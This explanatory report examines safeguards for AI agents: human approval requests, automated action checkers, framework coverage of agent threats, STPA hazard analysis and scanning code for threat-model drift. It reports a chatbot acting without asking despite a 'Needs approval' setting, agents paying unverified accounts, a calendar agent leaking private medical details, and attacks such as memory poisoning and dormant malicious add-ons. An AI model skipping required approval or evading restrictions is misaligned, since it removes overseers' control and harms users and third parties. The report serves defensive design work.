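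A program can check agents' actions without relying on a language model's judgement. The one behind Hossain and colleagues' approval requests tracks which files an agent built from which data, and it can block actions as well as describe them. In tests with two small models, it cut the number of malicious runs with completed violations from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But the program needs full records of what the agents did. When some records were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

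Automated checks can also make it unclear whether a person is still making the decision. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, even when they had chosen "Needs approval". Once, it drafted an email and said it had inferred permission from their message. A draft does little harm, but a company that relies on such a setting for payments should test that the setting stops the agent every time.

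### Whether approval can scale

Critics of human approval make two objections. The first concerns the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, expects companies to deploy thousands of them. The second is that approval turns into a habit. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argues that users drift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, even in products designed for individual approval.

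Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, so the drift away from approving each step is not simply neglect. Interrupting can work well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it works badly for a bank transfer.

Defenders of human approval reply that people should see only a few requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about the rest. The system sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Narrow permissions and sandboxes (isolated environments for running tools) further reduce the number of requests. However, sandboxes need maintenance, and an agent that has to reach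 outside systems cannot stay fully isolated.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each make five requests a day, and a reviewer spends 33 seconds on each request, the median for the best design in Hossain and colleagues' study. Reviewing them all would take about 46 hours a day, or nearly six people working full time. If rules and automated checks settle 99% of the requests, reviewing the remaining 50 takes less than half an hour. The critics are therefore right about having people review every request, but their objection has little force when people review only the 1% that remain.

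The evidence supports asking for approval less often, but fewer requests did not make people careful. Testers' refusals fell as requests accumulated. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about larger decisions, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Even early in a session, however, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands. In Yan's study, the model's review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 without missing any overreach, but people approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% when they had to decide on everything.

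Wu, Yang and colleagues take a middle position in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They consider permissions indispensable but conventional ones unsuited to agents, and propose software that learns from users' decisions. This would reduce the number of requests, but it would also copy users' mistakes. Software that learned from Yan's participants, for example, would allow much of the overreach they approved.

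None of these studies tested the defenders' full proposal, in which a trained person sees a few serious requests, each with complete information, and is responsible for the result. The measurements are strong evidence against using quick approvals as the main safeguard, but much weaker evidence about how well an accountant would review three changes of bank details a week.

That accountant's contribution will depend on having information that the software lacks. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who looks at the same screen as the software and clicks quickly adds almost nothing. In the purchasing system, the finance manager can phone the supplier on a number the company already had and ask whether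 the bank account has changed. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and a new bank account number deserves the same care.

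## Checking what the threat model misses and keeping it current

A team that works only from published lists of threats will miss any threat the lists leave out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing lists may miss some attacks specific to agents. Two recent studies try to measure these gaps, one in security frameworks and one in research. A team can also use a method that doesn't begin with a list of attacks.

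### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues started from an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and used generative AI to look for threats in each component and connection. They also prompted it to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single model without memory. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did a first review, and threats that were redundant, wrongly described or out of scope were revised or dropped. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, many of which combine several narrower threats.

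The researchers then scored 16 frameworks on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific safeguard. An item counts as covered if it scores at least 2.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which produced the Top 10 for agents, covered the most, with 126 of the 193 items (65.3%). Only 28 items (14.5%) scored 3, so a team would have to adapt OWASP's guidance for about half the list and would find very little for the remaining third. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI and a framework by two Amazon Web Services employees tied for second with 62.2%. MITRE's ATLAS covered 52.8% and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 50.8%. The other 11 frameworks each covered less than half.

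| Category | Items | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between agents and tools | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | Defense Department toolkit | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, ATLAS and the toolkit | 2.14 |
| Identity and origin of data | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | Defense Department toolkit | 1.68 |
| Exploitation of trust | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 |
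| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
| Workflow design | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 |

Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism, with an average of 1.231, followed by data leakage (1.340) and exploitation of trust (1.369). Non-determinism means that the same request can lead an agent to act differently each time. The purchasing agent might ask for approval in one test but not in the next, so a single successful test proves little.

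### Whether the 65.3% can be right

The paper's abstract says that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This cannot be true if OWASP covers 65.3% of the list, because a framework that covered at most half of each category would cover at most half of the list. The identity category alone disproves the claim, because OWASP's average score there of 2.16 out of 3 across 19 items requires at least 11 of them to score 2 or more.

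The abstract is probably a garbled version of the claim in a chart caption that no category reaches an average of 1.6 across the 16 frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues treat 1.6 as the level at which most frameworks give meaningful coverage. Even this claim is doubtful, because an average does not show how many frameworks scored at least 2. Memory poisoning's average of 1.578 could mean that 58% of the scores, a majority, were 2 and the rest were 1.

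The list is a bigger problem than the abstract. Coverage here means overlap with threats an AI proposed, so adding more unfamiliar items would lower every framework's score. Five items received no coverage from any framework. Three involve two specialised planning algorithms that many agents do not use, and a fourth is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a leftover category that no framework could address directly. One of the description's ten parts covers an NVIDIA product, so some threats may not apply to a company that uses other software.

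The expert review was also limited. The abstract says "domain experts" validated the threats, but the method section describes an initial round with one professional. The planned literature search on each threat was still under way when the paper appeared. Every item also counts equally, so a threat that leads to a fraudulent payment has no more weight than one that charges computing costs to the wrong agent.

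The ranking at the top is therefore fragile. Only six items separate OWASP from the two frameworks in second place, and ATLAS's score reflects a version with 14 tactics, before MITRE added lateral movement. The comparison is still a reasonable argument for using more than one framework, since OWASP and ATLAS are strong in different categories. OWASP's 65.3% score does not mean that following it removes 65.3% of the risk.

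### Where research is thin

Chu's survey covers research on threats, not guidance. Chu screened 1,634 records, kept 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026, and sorted them into a grid of seven layers and four time classes. Some papers fit more than one cell, so there are 144 placements. Only nine placements (6.3%) concern slow attacks, which span sessions or are not tied to them, on the upper three layers (coordination between agents, installed tools and packages, and governance).

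Researchers have studied the upper three layers less and slow attacks less, but the counts do not suggest that they avoid the combination in particular. The upper three layers have 38 of the 144 placements, and the two slow classes have 39. If layer and speed were unrelated, about ten placements would fall into both groups (38 × 39 ÷ 144), which is close to the actual count of nine.

The 6.3% is approximate because Chu did all the coding alone. One coding rule probably lowers the figure by assigning ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster time class. Another raises it by including 26 recent preprints that qualified only because they address sparsely studied areas. The share stays below 9% in Chu's sensitivity analysis, so the general finding seems to hold. A count of papers cannot establish Chu's further claim that these threats are the most severe.

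Seven of the 28 cells have no published defence, and three of them contain documented attacks. The survey includes only 18 papers on defences, so some empty cells are unsurprising. It also largely excludes vendor advisories and security conference talks, and companies may have defences that never appeared in a paper. One empty cell covers dormant attacks through installed tools and packages, such as a malicious add-on that behaves normally for months. Against such attacks, the purchasing team should rely mainly on limits in the payment software.

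None of the benchmarks in the survey tests slow attacks. If a vendor advertises a high detection rate, the team should ask whether any test attacks lasted beyond one session. The team can also test this itself by planting a harmless false note in a supplier's record and checking in a later session whether an agent acts on it.

Tests of multi-agent systems are scarce as well. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) examines 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents, all with released materials. Only six tested multi-agent systems. The paper states that this count describes the selected studies, not all research.

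### Starting from losses instead of attacks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, to study interactions between components, which local logs rarely show in full. They also recommend its security extension, STPA-Sec, and a related method called CAST for investigating incidents.

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that a controller issues control actions to a process and receives feedback about its state. In the purchasing system, the orchestrator controls the ordering agent, which controls the payment software. The finance manager controls payments by approving or refusing them, and depends on the approval request for feedback.

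*RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps, which would work as follows for the purchasing system:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the system's boundary. One loss is money paid to the wrong party, and a hazard is a payment based on an unverified account number.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions by asking how each command could lead to a hazard.
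4. Work out scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen.
5. Write requirements that prevent the unsafe actions.

The third step gives the method most of its reach, because it considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example in the purchasing system |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Payments continue after a supplier reports that its email account was stolen |
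| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | The ordering agent pays an account that nobody has verified |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ordering agent pays before the finance manager replies |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A standing approval remains valid after the contract ends |

All of these examples could happen without an attacker. An attacker might have caused the early payment, but so might a lost message, or two agents that each assumed the other had asked for approval. Requiring the payment software to wait for a valid approval protects against all three causes.

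Attack stages describe what an intruder does, so they are poorly suited to finding failures to act. They can also miss harm from a system that works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that surrounding conditions can cause a loss even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls methods such as STPA labour-intensive. *RL-STPA* describes STPA as a worst-case analysis, so a team may still need to rate likelihood to decide what to fix first. STPA also doesn't cover how attackers hide instructions or steal credentials, so the team still needs catalogues such as ATLAS, particularly in the fourth step, when it looks for the causes of an unsafe action.

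AI can help with this work by suggesting threats that a team would not have considered, but somebody who knows the system has to check both the description the AI received and the threats it left out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI-assisted analysis tools and finds hazards in the tools themselves. For example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report while errors remain unresolved. Nguyen and colleagues' AI-generated threats need the same checks.

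### A calendar agent that leaks private information

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting. The agent moves it and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals details of the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and the user had approved the change to the meeting without seeing the email.

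The analysis starts with everyone affected, including colleagues who never use the agent. The analyst lists what each person values, turns each value into a possible loss, looks for behaviour that could cause that loss, and writes a requirement. The user's privacy leads to a rule that emails must not include anything private to people other than the recipient. The colleagues' need for timely news leads to a rule that the agent must email every attendee after each change. A list of attacks would probably miss the second rule, because the harm comes from the agent failing to send an email.

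Doshi and colleagues want a program outside the agent to enforce these rules. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and request confirmation for ambiguous or high-stakes ones, such as including private information in an email. This helps with the approval list because the company can trace each confirmation request to a loss that somebody wants to prevent. If nobody can name the loss, the company can probably drop the request.

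The results are preliminary because Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the design and had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls. Within sequences of limited length, a checker found leaks without the rules and none with them. The protection also depends on accurate labels, since the program would let the appointment's title through if the calendar had marked it as public.

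One agent with three tools is also much simpler than a multi-agent system. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow task because precise requirements are hard to write for general-purpose agents. In their adapted steps, they go from losses to requirements without drawing the control structure. A team with several agents should draw it, to see which agents can command which others.

### Which changes call for a new look

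A threat model describes the system as it was when the team drew up the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise testing agents under changes in tools, models and access to resources, and with other agents present or absent. The same changes should prompt a review of the threat model and the approval list. The questions in the table apply this advice to the purchasing system.

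| Change | Question for the threat model | Question for the approval list |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | What data could leave through it, and who controls what it returns? | Does the list cover every action the tool can take? |
| New agent or connection | Whose output will the agent trust, and who will act on its output? | Can anyone now reach a payment without triggering a request? |
| New permission or higher limit | What could an attacker do by misleading this agent? | Has a minor action become a high-impact one? |
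| Different underlying model | Which safeguards relied on the old model refusing or asking? | Does the agent still stop for approval in repeated tests? |

The last change, to the model itself, is the easiest to overlook because the diagram stays the same. A supplier may update the model without anyone at the company changing the code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a constraint that safeguards must match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. A more capable model may get around a restriction in a way its predecessor never tried, so a team cannot assume that old test results still apply.

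Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's output, and nobody added a tool or granted a permission when this reliance became dangerous. The team therefore also needs scheduled reviews. The agencies suggest regular outside reviews of the system's privileged parts and periodic checks of the register of approved agents against the agents actually running.

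A review can also shorten the approval list. If the company removes a tool or lowers a spending limit, some approval requests may no longer be needed.

### Checking each code change automatically

Software can catch some of these changes as developers make them. In a February 2026 article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Steven Leath and Ken Huang describe how TITO, the code scanner that uses MAESTRO's layers, can do this. Leath created TITO and Huang created MAESTRO, so both have an interest in TITO's success.

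Their main concern is "threat model drift", which happens when a developer adds a tool, rewrites a prompt, installs a plug-in or changes how an agent stores memories, and the original threat model no longer describes the system. TITO can scan every proposed code change, post its findings beside the code and block the change if it finds a serious threat.

Leath and Huang demonstrate the scan on an agent that can run commands, handle files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the threats involved data crossing a trust boundary without a check. Each was of medium severity, but together they showed that nothing checked the data between the user's message and the database.

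TITO can also compare the threats before and after a change and report only the difference, which seems essential in practice. Leath and Huang say that every agent with access to tools has critical findings, so a rule that blocked code whenever a full scan found one would block every change to such an agent. A full scan can also produce more recommendations than anyone will read, such as the 204 for one moderately complex agent. With the comparison, a developer who adds a payment tool sees the threats that the tool introduces.

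The article gives no rate of missed threats or false alarms. Leath and Huang report that teams add more checks once they see these comparisons, but give no figures. TITO covers only the first three of MAESTRO's layers, because the others depend on information mostly outside the code. A program to track how out of date a threat model has become was still only planned.

TITO would therefore detect a developer adding a payment tool to the ordering agent, but it could miss an administrator raising that agent's spending limit in the finance system or a supplier updating the underlying model. The company needs a separate way to report these changes to the team, such as a required notice before anyone alters an agent's permissions.

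The article does not describe a check of the approval list either, but a team could add a simple one. If a code change gives an agent a tool that is not on the list, the software would reject the change until someone decides which of the tool's actions need approval.
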